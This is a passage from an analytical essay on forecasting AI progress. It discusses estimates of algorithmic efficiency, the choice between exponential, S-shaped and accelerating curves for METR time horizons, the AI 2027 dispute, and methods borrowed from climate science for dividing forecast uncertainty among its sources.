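| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training loss on three collections of text, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) | 1.43 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability of leading models across 38 benchmarks | 6× (1–50×) | 2.58 |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | A judgement covering all training, including post-training | 10× (2–50×) | 3.32 |
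| MIRI | Least compute needed to reach a given capability, 2023–2025, including post-training | 16–60× | 4.0–5.9 |

Averaging the gains in the column would make little sense. For example, if reasoning methods saved a lot of compute after 2023, the 2.7× and 16× estimates could both be right, each for the period and stage of training it covers.

The difference between catching up and advancing matters most for the small model, which follows the best public system. A developer can often match an existing model with far less compute through distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's outputs. The newsletter cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its larger teacher's capabilities while using about 3% of the compute. Distillation does not make a new best system possible, however, so MIRI's figures are probably too high as values of a, even if they correctly describe how fast others catch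 up.

The estimate also depends on the performance level that researchers choose as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses an earlier finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Early models could have reached an easier target with somewhat more compute, so the gain from methods would look smaller. If the target were hard enough, no feasible amount of compute would have let them reach it, and almost all the progress would seem to come from methods.

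Most of these estimates count better data as algorithmic progress. The newsletter argues that better data may explain most of the gain. Its reasons are that developers now spend billions on filtered and synthetic data, and that the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, are too similar to account for the million-fold gain that 10× a year implies. But when a larger model wrote the synthetic data and researchers didn't count its compute, some of the apparent efficiency gain comes from that compute.

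Close agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known estimates of about 3× to 4× a year. One is based on the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one is based on the falling prices of open models. A forecaster should not treat them as three measurements of the same quantity.

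Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely even when they share a definition. The estimates of 4× and 20× from LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 use the same definition and nearly the same method, so the gap between them mostly reflects parametric uncertainty.

### Why the record cannot separate a from s

Developers adopted better methods while also increasing compute, so for every value of a in the small model, some value of s fits past growth exactly.

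| Efficiency gain per year | a | s | Past growth, s(c + a) | Growth if compute stops, s × a | Time to a one-month horizon if compute stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.58 | 0.71 | 2.79 | 1.13 | 1,093 days |
| 6× | 2.58 | 0.57 | 2.79 | 1.47 | 841 days |
| 16× | 4.00 | 0.44 | 2.79 | 1.77 | 701 days |

All rows give the same date if compute keeps growing fivefold a year, but their dates span more than a year if compute stops growing. The 2025 paper's full range of 1× to 50× would give 0 to 1.98 doublings a year.

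Combining the lowest a in the table with the lowest s would imply that the horizon used to double every 212 days, and combining the highest values would imply 81 days, but METR measured 131. It is therefore better to draw a at random and calculate s as 2.79/(2.32 + a).

Collecting more models of the same sort reduces the uncertainty only slowly. When a regression estimates the separate effects of two inputs, the variance of each estimate is proportional to 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the inputs. If the logarithm of compute and the release date have a correlation of 0.99, the standard errors are about seven times as large as they would be if the two were uncorrelated. Researchers would need about 50 times as many models to reach the same precision as with uncorrelated inputs.

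Even a very large dataset could give the wrong estimate. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out that companies choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their methods are, for example in small experiments. Suppose a company with unusually good methods trains on more data. Its loss falls for both reasons, but a formula that assumes equally good methods everywhere in a given year would attribute all of the improvement to the data. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, Parker Whitfill has argued that this bias could make estimates too high or too low, and that true progress could be up to nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

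### Data that would separate them

The most direct way to measure s is to hold methods fixed and vary compute, as in the LLaMA families. The 2025 paper also found that time horizons rise roughly in proportion to e^(3.69 × capability). Combining this with its formula for capability gives s = 3.69k. The average k implies s = 0.62, in which case an efficiency gain of about 4.5× a year would fit METR's trend. Individually, the three families give values of s from 0.44, which implies a gain of about 16× a year, to 0.74, which implies about 2.7×.

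The existing data therefore cover the whole range in the table. The LLaMA models are also much weaker than today's best systems, and s may differ for stronger models. If a developer published time horizons for five or six sizes of a recent model, all trained with the same recipe, forecasters could estimate s much better.

Researchers can also hold compute fixed and vary the methods. Epoch AI's newsletter compares gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, with GPT-3 from 2020, which used about the same training compute. The newer model's much better score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, implies algorithmic progress of 2× to 5× a year. This is weak evidence because it comes from one pair of models and one well-known test, and developers may have prepared the newer model for that kind of question.

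A stronger test would be to train a model using old methods and modern amounts of compute, for example by repeating GPT-4's training with ten times the compute. Repeating Gundlach and colleagues' experiments at larger scales would also show whether a depends on c. Both would be expensive, and companies have little commercial reason to train large models with outdated methods.

A real break in compute growth would provide evidence without a special experiment. After a one-year stop, the predicted horizon is about 55% longer in the 16× row than in the 3× row. METR's interval for Mythos Preview spans a factor of more than six, so one new measurement would probably not distinguish the two predictions. Forecasters would need to test several models from before and after the break on the same tasks. They would also need each model's training compute, which companies now seldom publish.

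## Choosing the curve from inputs to performance

The small model assumes that the time horizon grows exponentially. This assumption is a source of structural uncertainty because other plausible curves give quite different dates.

### Four curves

All the curves in this table start at 16 hours and at first grow at the same rate, a doubling every 131 days.

| Curve | Formula | Assumption | Time to 167 hours | Time to 2,000 hours |
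|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | H = H₀ + bt | The horizon gains the same number of hours every year | 4.9 years | 64 years |
| Exponential | H = H₀ × 2^(t/T) | Every doubling takes the same time, T | 443 days | 2.5 years |
| S-curve | H = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | Growth slows as the horizon approaches a ceiling, K (here 400 hours) | 516 days | Never |
| Faster than exponential | H = H₀ × (1 − δt/T)^(−q) | Each doubling takes a fraction δ less time than the last (here 10%) | 393 days | 1.9 years |

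In the S-curve, m is the inflection point, the date when the horizon is gaining the most hours per day. In the last formula, q is ln 2 divided by −ln(1 − δ), or 6.6 for δ = 10%. The horizon on that curve becomes infinite at t = T/δ, which is 1,310 days from the start. Some other curves grow faster than an exponential but never become infinite, such as one whose logarithm follows a parabola.

Early data cannot distinguish an S-curve from an exponential. If an exponential with the same early growth has value X, the S-curve has value X/(1 + X/K), where K is its ceiling. When X is a tenth of K, the S-curve is 9% lower than the exponential. At the inflection point it is one doubling lower, which is still less than the 2.7 doublings covered by METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview. The accelerating curve is also hard to detect. Its horizon is 24% longer than the exponential's after one year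 and 4.5 times as long after two.

METR uses an exponential curve because a straight line and a hyperbolic curve fitted its data for 2019 to March 2025 much worse. It rejects the S-curve because it has seen no slowdown, and it warns that small differences in early data can produce S-curves with "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings).

### An S-curve fitted in early 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that a plateau was just as plausible. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found that it had already passed its inflection point, on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

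That comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues measured errors in units of time, while METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon. In units of time, a 20% error on a three-hour horizon counts about a thousand times as much as a 20% error on a five-minute one, so the newest few models largely determine the result. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, which gives it an advantage because both curves' errors were measured on the data used to fit them.

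An S-curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. METR measured horizons of around 94 to 109 minutes for the leading models released between April and July 2025, which suggests a ceiling of three to four hours if those models marked the inflection point. This simple S-curve failed within months, because Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and even the lower end of its interval, five hours, was above the ceiling.

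Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that is harder to dismiss. It multiplies an S-curve for basic ability by a factor that depends on a second S-curve, for reasoning. The fitted inflection points were in November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. They proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing quickly until the last inflection point and then levels off. If AI works this way, past exponential growth came from new technologies arriving as gains from old ones slowed, and anyone extending the trend assumes that more will arrive. Ge and colleagues did not offer this model as a forecast, and they also considered continued exponential growth plausible.

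### The doubling time depends on the period

A forecaster who settles on an exponential still has to decide how much of the past to fit. METR published three doubling times in January 2026:

| Period fitted | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 665 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 443 days (362 to 545) |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 300 days |

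The interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 reflects parametric uncertainty, because it is calculated by assuming a constant rate over that period. It spreads the forecast date over 183 days. The choice of period is a structural uncertainty, because it depends on whether and when the rate changed, and it spreads the date over 365 days. METR's original interval for the doubling time since 2019 was 162 to 223 days, which does not overlap with the interval since 2023.

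An interval estimated from one period leaves out the uncertainty about which period to use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of how AI might speed up its own development, gives the horizon a yearly growth rate of 1.93 in natural-log units, with a range of 1.57 to 2.36. Those figures match METR's doubling time and interval for the period since 2023. METR's doubling times since 2019 and since 2024 imply rates of 1.29 and 2.86, both outside that range.

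The estimated trend also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's original suite and 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and therefore measure a slightly different trend.

The January figures also predate a correction in March that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. For a line drawn from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, a 20% cut to Opus 4.5's horizon would lengthen a 131-day doubling time to about 137 days. That change is small compared with the effect of choosing another period.

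### The acceleration of 2024

The period matters so much because progress seems to have sped up in 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, using the method from Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper. Epoch AI took the best score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025, which left 17 models. It then compared how well the scores fit one straight line and two lines joined at a break. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

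Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared the fits using the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which penalise extra parameters. The two-line fit scored better on both. When Epoch resampled the models, it scored better about 90% of the time on the Akaike criterion and 80% on the Bayesian. The 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch did not test a smoothly accelerating curve, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break.

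Epoch attributes the speed-up to reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. But the 90% interval for the break ends on 19 August 2024, before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September. Epoch's method may explain the mismatch because it required the two lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump, the second line would have to start rising before they appeared.

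Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped that requirement. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch fitted each curve to early data, scored the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process.

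On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. For WeirdML, a single line was best. This may be because the test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the settings where companies have concentrated their reinforcement learning, or because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so other skills may not have accelerated as much.

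Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that ECI scores grew by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. Extending the non-reasoning line gives a score of about 144 for June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162. The line's 90% prediction interval extended only about five points either way near the end of the period used to fit it, and because the interval was based on one training method, it could not have accounted for the arrival of another.

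Forecasting with a doubling time measured since 2024 therefore means assuming that reasoning models will keep improving at the same rate, while a doubling time measured since 2019 averages over several training methods. The recent period seems the better guide for a forecast of a year or two, because companies still use the new methods. Over longer periods, another change of method becomes more likely. It could speed up progress, or it could be needed just to maintain progress if the gains from reinforcement learning run out first.

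### The curve inside the measurement

METR's estimates already depend on another curve, a logistic one that links a task's length to the chance of success. In March 2026, METR found a mistake in how it had fitted this curve. The software should have chosen the values of h and β that made the observed passes and failures most likely, but it also penalized large values of β in proportion to β². This made the curves too flat, which lengthened the 50% horizons of strong systems and shortened those of weak ones. Removing the penalty caused the cut of up to 20%.

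One alternative curve that METR tested capped the predicted chance of success at 99.5%, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Others had thicker tails or averaged results over tasks of similar length. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. A curve can therefore understate a system's reliability on short tasks while overstating it on long ones.

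The penalty had pulled every slope towards zero for no good reason. When METR pulled the slopes towards their average instead, predictions for omitted task families kept improving as the pull got stronger, so a single slope for all systems did best. The data for each system are too noisy to estimate a separate slope.

METR also tried to correct for errors in the listed task lengths. Because it could not remove the errors, it created 200 datasets with added noise at each of several noise levels, measured how the added noise changed the horizon, and extended that relationship back to zero noise. After this correction, four methods gave 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. On private tasks alone, the range was 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes. The methods disagreed much less than before, although the same amount of added noise sometimes had no effect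 on the horizon and sometimes more than doubled it. In a simpler check, METR capped all task lengths at eight hours, which reduced recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

These choices can also change the trend, because they affect the newest systems most. A line from GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, to Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, gives a doubling time of 141 days. If the noise correction reduces the Opus 4.6 figure to 7 hours 38 minutes, the doubling time is 155 days.

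METR also considers human time a very imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined this problem using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They fitted a flexible curve, shared by all the systems, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The curve was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Their models predicted held-out results better than METR's.

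So equal multiples of the horizon are not equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading systems passed 30 minutes around the end of 2024, so their fast growth since then probably reflects a larger gain in ability than the horizon alone suggests. The flat stretch does not directly affect a forecast that starts at 16 hours. However, METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate up to 167 hours.

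Other scales have the same problem. The forum post *General capability* points out that modelling assumptions determine the size of an ECI point. IQ is similar, in that a 15-point difference need not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Stretching the top of the scale would turn a linear trend into an accelerating one, so a forecaster who calls progress linear or exponential has to specify the scale.

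### From compute to loss to score

A forecaster can predict benchmark scores from compute instead of extending past scores over time. This takes two curves, one from compute to loss and another from loss to benchmark score. The second is usually less reliable, because loss averages over billions of predictions and falls smoothly, while a benchmark may count only whether the final answer is correct.

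A made-up multiple-choice test with four options shows the difficulty:

S = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(40(L − 1.95)))

S is the share of correct answers and L is the loss. A model with a loss of 2.05 would score 26%, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. At a loss of 1.95 it would score 62.5%, and at 1.90 it would score 91%. Near the middle of the curve, an error of 0.01 (about half a per cent) in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by 7.5 percentage points.

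The second curve is also hard to fit in advance. If all the models tested so far have losses above 2.05, their scores are within about 1.4 points of guessing. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone produces errors of that size, so forecasters can learn almost nothing from the scores about where the curve will rise or how steeply. They can partly avoid this problem by using the probability a model gives to the correct answer, which changes before the score does. Meta did this for its Llama 3 models in 2024. It extrapolated over four orders of magnitude in compute and slightly underestimated the largest model's score on a science test.

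In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI tested how well compute predicts scores, using eleven model architectures across five orders of magnitude in compute. When he extrapolated over a tenfold increase in compute (about 17 months at fivefold growth a year), the average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, but 18 points for individual tasks. If the errors on the 23 tasks were independent and about 18 points each, the combined score's error would have been less than 4 points, so the tasks probably share some of their errors.

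In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto reduced the results of about 100 public models on standard tests to a few underlying abilities. They then used an S-curve to predict results on a harder test from these abilities, without predicting loss. Within each family of models, the abilities rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, although some families used compute more efficiently than others. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted the results of stronger ones, including on some skills that seem to appear suddenly, and results on simpler tests predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks. The method needs at least some of the weaker models to do better than chance on the harder test, and it depends on future models having a similar mix of abilities.

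In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed published data on 46 tasks and found that scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly minor changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely. These findings can be reconciled with Ruan's more optimistic ones, because Ruan and his co-authors pooled many tests into a few abilities, while Lourie and his co-authors examined tasks one by one. A forecaster should therefore trust the two-step route more for a broad index than for a single test, and should check both steps on models left out of the fit.

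### The faster-than-exponential curve in AI 2027

The best-known dispute over curves concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. One of the models behind its dates, by Eli Lifland and colleagues, extrapolated METR's time horizon to the point where AI could do the work of a company's best programmers. The model gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the form in the last row of the table of curves.

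The modellers gave several reasons why the curve might rise faster than an exponential. METR's trend already seemed to have sped up in 2024. Going from one-month to two-month tasks may also require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks, since a person who can manage a month's work can usually manage two months' work. They also argued that an AI system able to match people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the curve must eventually become faster than exponential if such a system is possible.

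In a June 2025 critique, the blogger titotal, a physicist, argued that these reasons were too weak to justify the particular curve. He also objected that the curve reaches infinity on a date that hardly depends on current capability. In the small model, if the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, a 16-hour horizon reaches a working year in 681 days. Starting from one second would take 1,191 days, only 17 months longer. With a constant 131-day doubling time, exponential growth from one second would take more than eight years.

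He also argued that the curve fitted the past poorly. Extending it back from a 16-hour horizon in March 2026, with the current doubling taking 131 days, puts the 4-minute horizon about 4.7 years earlier, but GPT-4 reached that level only three years earlier. If each doubling time shrank by less, the curve would fit better and give later dates.

Lifland accepted part of the criticism and revised the model, but argued that faster-than-exponential growth was plausible. A poor fit to past data matters less if growth accelerates only once systems have most of the skills that long tasks require. But in that case past data cannot support the 10% figure either, so the figure rests on judgement. In December 2025 the group replaced the model with one that links the horizon to effective compute. The new model still allowed doublings to become easier, but it predicted full automation of coding years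 later than the old one, mainly because it assumed that AI research tools would help less before then.

The argument about infinite horizons is reasonable, but it does not establish when the curve bends, so a forecaster could accept it and still use an exponential for the next few years. The choice of curve has little effect on the working-month date, which 10% shortening brings forward by only 50 days, but it moves the working-year date by more than seven months.

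### Tasks AI cannot yet do

Every curve in this section extrapolates from past scores, but some forecasting targets have almost none. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an Epoch AI newsletter, that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI can already do to some extent but badly for tasks it cannot do at all. His example is a 2016 table of what AI could do, by the prominent AI researcher Andrew Ng. The table did not mention programming, mathematics, image generation or question answering, all of which had become central to AI by 2025.

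Suppose scores on a new robotics benchmark go from 1% to 2% to 4% in successive years. If the score keeps rising by the latest gain of two points a year, in a straight line, it reaches 50% after another 23 years. If the odds of success roughly double each year, as on an S-curve, it reaches 50% in less than five years. Three scores so close to zero provide little evidence for either curve.

For such tasks, Erdil proposes starting from the human brain. He takes its computing power as about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ over the first 30 years of life. Developers already train models with more than that, so he concludes that what they lack is an algorithm as good as the brain's. He estimates that evolution found one using at most about 10⁴⁵ operations, while people had so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ on AI. He treats each order of magnitude in between as equally likely to be the amount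 of compute needed to find the algorithm. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15, giving a 20% chance of success, which he halves to 10% to allow for errors in the model. He considers 10% too low, because developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

This estimate depends heavily on assumptions. Starting from 10²⁶ instead of 10³⁰ would lower the 20% to 16%, and the evidence doesn't require an even spread. However, the estimate avoids treating a score near zero as a sign that success is decades away. This kind of estimate is less necessary for the small model, because AI systems already complete many long software tasks, but a forecast about household robots would have to rely almost entirely on it.

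## Combining the uncertainties and finding which dominates

A forecaster who has separate ranges for the starting level, the growth in compute, the constants and the curve still needs to combine them into a single range for the forecast. The variances of independent errors add. A variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Adding the widths of the ranges instead would usually make the combined range too wide, because independent errors partly cancel out.

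### The variance formula

Dietze derives a formula for the variance of a forecast from his equation for the next state of a system. He approximates f by a straight line near the expected values and assumes that errors in the state, drivers and parameters are uncorrelated:

Var(Yₜ₊₁) ≈ (∂f/∂Y)² Var(Yₜ) + (∂f/∂X)² Var(X) + (∂f/∂θ)² [Var(θ) + Var(α)] + Var(ε)

The derivatives, called sensitivities, measure how far the prediction moves when one quantity changes by one unit. Each source contributes its variance times its squared sensitivity, so a very uncertain quantity matters little if the prediction barely depends on it.

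The first term covers initial conditions. Each prediction becomes the starting state for the next step, so this term is multiplied by the same factor each time. It grows exponentially if the sensitivity is above one and fades if it is below one. Dietze forecast a Michigan forest's carbon uptake in half-hour steps and found a sensitivity of about 0.8. At that value, about 1% of the variance from the starting state remains after five hours.

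The small model measures the time horizon in doublings. Its sensitivity to the starting level is exactly one, so an error in that level stays the same size throughout the forecast.

The second term covers driving forces. The sensitivity to c, the growth in compute, is st. It increases with time because a wrong growth rate adds the same error every year, so the variance grows with t². The third term covers parameters and behaves the same way, but also includes α, the variation between sites or developers. The last term is process error.

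The formula fails badly if a forecaster ignores important correlations. Suppose the forecaster gives equal weight to the three pairs of a and s that fit past growth, with efficiency gains of 3×, 6× and 16× a year, but treats a and s as independent. The formula then gives a variance of 0.64t², but the true variance is zero while compute grows fivefold, because every pair implies the same growth in the horizon. Including the covariance in the formula cancels nearly all of the 0.64t².

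The straight-line approximation is inaccurate when the result is a date. In the small model, the horizon reaches a working year after 2.5 years. If it grew by 1.86 doublings a year instead of 2.79, it would take 1.2 years longer, but the approximation gives a delay of only 0.8 years. The late side of a range of dates is therefore usually longer than the early side.

### Sampling and sensitivity tests

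Monte Carlo sampling runs the full model with randomly drawn inputs, so it doesn't need the straight-line approximation. With 10,000 draws, a probability near 50% is accurate to within about one percentage point, but only for the model and distributions the forecaster chose. More draws can't correct a range that is too narrow or add a curve that nobody considered.

Dietze used 500 draws for the forest and divided the variance both by applying the formula and by running a series of forecasts that added one source of uncertainty at a time. The results were similar but not identical, because the second method includes interactions between sources. Process error dominated the forecasts for individual half hours but mattered much less for the 16-day total, because random errors partly averaged out.

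A one-at-a-time test moves a single input from its low value to its high value while the others stay fixed. It takes little computation and is easy to explain, but it can miss interactions between inputs. Suppose the scarcer of power and chips limits the largest training run, and the supply of each could be one unit or two. If both start at one unit, doubling either alone changes nothing, so neither appears to matter, even though doubling both would double the size of the run.

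Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, use all the combinations. The first-order index of an input Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average outcome once Xᵢ is known, so the index is the share of the variance that learning Xᵢ would remove on average. The total-effect index is the share that would remain after learning every input except Xᵢ. In the example, the four equally likely combinations allow runs of 1, 1, 1 and 2 units. Power and chips each have a first-order index of one third, and their interaction accounts for the remaining third, so each has a total-effect index of two thirds.

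The indices normally assume independent inputs. When inputs are dependent, as a and s are, there is no unique way to divide the variance between them. The indices also depend on the ranges the forecaster chose, so doubling one input's range raises its share. And because they measure only variance, they can give a low rank to an input that matters mainly for an unlikely early date, which may be the date a government most needs to prepare for.

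### How climate scientists divide the uncertainty

The best-known partition of this kind comes from climate science. In *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, Hawkins and Sutton (2009) asked how much of the uncertainty could be removed by research. They fitted a smooth curve to each of 45 temperature projections, which came from 15 climate models each run under three emissions scenarios.

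The variance around those curves is internal variability, the natural fluctuation of the climate. The variance between models under the same emissions, averaged over the scenarios, is model uncertainty. The variance between the average projections for the three scenarios is scenario uncertainty. Hawkins and Sutton assumed the three did not interact and added them up.

These categories only partly match the four kinds. Scenario uncertainty is the same as driving-force uncertainty, but model uncertainty combines structural and parametric uncertainty, and internal variability combines uncertainty about the initial state with process error.

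The shares change with how far ahead the projection extends. For regional temperatures over the next decade, internal variability made up 40% to 60% of the total uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty was the largest source almost everywhere. By the ninth, scenario uncertainty dominated over much of the globe, although model uncertainty remained larger at high latitudes. The choice of emissions scenario hardly affected projections for the first 30 years because the climate responds to emissions with a delay.

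The shares also depend on what is being forecast. On a poster about the same work, Hawkins and Sutton reported that internal variability accounts for 60% to 85% of the uncertainty in the next decade's June-to-August rainfall, compared with about half for temperature. Better models would therefore improve temperature projections more than rainfall projections.

The method needed testing because fitting a smooth curve to a model's run can count a slow natural fluctuation as part of the model's response to emissions. Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, tested it on seven climate models, each run 16 to 100 times from slightly different starting conditions. They took the runs of one model and treated each as if it came from a different model. The true model uncertainty was therefore zero, and any that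 the method estimated was error.

For global temperature, this error peaked around 2020 at about 10% of total uncertainty (8% to 20% depending on the model) and fell below 5% by 2040. For temperature over the British Isles, it reached up to 50%. Lehner and colleagues concluded that the method works reasonably well for global averages but can count internal variability as model uncertainty in smaller regions.

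They also found that the shares depended on which generation of climate models they used. For local temperatures in 2045–2054, scenario uncertainty averaged 65% of the total in the older generation and 26% in the newer one. The newer models disagreed more with one another, and their scenarios began to diverge nine years later than the older models' scenarios. A percentage share therefore depends on the models and scenarios used as well as on the climate.

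Even a correct partition describes only the spread of predictions. As Hawkins and Sutton point out, that spread need not match the size of the models' actual errors. If every model leaves out the same process, their predictions can be close together and all be wrong.

### Dividing up the small model

The same calculation works for the small model, with variances measured in squared doublings of the time horizon. A normal distribution's 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so we can convert METR's published intervals into variances.

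| Kind of uncertainty | Assumption | Variance after t years |
|---|---|---|
| Initial-condition | Today's horizon has a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours | 0.47 |
| Parametric | The doubling time since 2023 has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days | 0.085t² |
| Structural | The trends since 2019, 2023 and 2024 are equally likely to continue | 0.84t² |
| Driving-force | Compute is equally likely to grow 7×, 5× or 2× a year | 0.30t² |

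The interval for today's horizon is 2.69 doublings wide, which gives a standard deviation of 0.69 and a variance of 0.47. The interval for the doubling time corresponds to growth of 2.27 to 3.41 doublings a year, which gives a standard deviation of 0.29. The three trends correspond to 1.86, 2.79 and 4.10 doublings a year, with a variance of 0.84. The three rates of compute growth are 2.81, 2.32 and 1 doubling a year, with a variance of 0.58, which becomes 0.30 when multiplied by s² (about 0.51).

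| Share of total variance | 3 months | 1 year | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial-condition | 86% | 28% | 2% |
| Parametric | 1% | 5% | 7% |
| Structural | 10% | 50% | 67% |
| Driving-force | 3% | 17% | 24% |
| Standard deviation, in doublings | 0.74 | 1.30 | 4.48 |

Uncertainty in the starting level accounts for more than half of the variance only for the first seven months. Better measurement would therefore help short forecasts most. Halving the standard deviation of today's horizon would narrow the three-month range by 40% and the four-year range by only 1%.

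These shares also depend on leaving out process error and on assuming that the four sources are independent and that compute grows at the same rate every year. If the growth rate instead varied independently from year to year, good and bad years would partly cancel out, and the driving-force variance after four years would be 1.2 instead of 4.7. The true variance is probably between these two values, because a shortage of chips or money can last several years.

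The structural term covers only the choice between exponentials with different doubling times. On the accelerating curve, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 1,310 days. Giving that curve any weight would therefore make the four-year variance infinite. Percentiles would remain usable, because they depend on what share of possible futures reach the target by a given date and not on how far those futures overshoot it.

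Percentiles are also easier to use when the result is a date. Combining the three trends with the three rates of compute growth gives nine equally likely cases. If the starting level and the parametric error are normally distributed in each case, the median time to a one-month horizon is about 15 months, and the 80% range is nine to 33 months. The chance of reaching that horizon is 31% within one year and 80% within two years.

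### Counting the same cause twice

The structural and driving-force terms overlap, because the three trends differ partly in how fast the inputs grew. Suppose progress since 2024 was fast because developers rapidly increased the compute they used for reinforcement learning. The trend since 2024, with its 89-day doubling time, would already reflect that increase. Combining this trend with sevenfold compute growth shortens the doubling time to 82 days, but it would count part of that increase twice.

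Growth in total training compute cannot explain the whole difference between the trends. With s and a at their usual values, compute would have had to grow about 2× a year to produce the slowest trend and 18× a year to produce the fastest. Epoch AI measured about 5× a year since 2020. However, compute for reinforcement learning grew much faster than total training compute for a time, so a single compute figure probably misses part of the change in inputs.

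In the extreme case, the spread between the trends already includes all the driving-force uncertainty, and the four-year standard deviation falls from 4.5 to 3.9 doublings. Structure then accounts for 88% of the variance if the forecaster labels this overlap structural, and 57% if they label it driving-force. It is the largest source either way, but stating its share more precisely than this range would have little meaning.

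The trends also share evidence, because all three fitting periods include the models released since 2024. They are therefore not independent measurements, and weighting them equally is a judgement.

### What published AI models do

Most published models of AI progress draw their inputs at random, but few show which inputs matter most. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors estimated the compute needed for transformative AI, AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She compared it with biological reference points such as the computing power of the human brain. According to Sarma and colleagues, the report gave a median date of around 2050, and modest changes to the biological estimates can move that date by decades. Analyses that use newer trends in such models give central dates around 2030.

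Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model estimates the compute requirement from the length of text a judge needs to tell a model's work from a human expert's. Needing a longer text implies a more capable model. Epoch AI gave this length an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. It also assumed that human judges need more text than a perfect judge, with a median of 53 times as much. It based both distributions on polls of its own staff. Each simulation then projects spending, chips and algorithms until effective compute exceeds the requirement. The probability of meeting the requirement by a given year is the share of simulations that do so.

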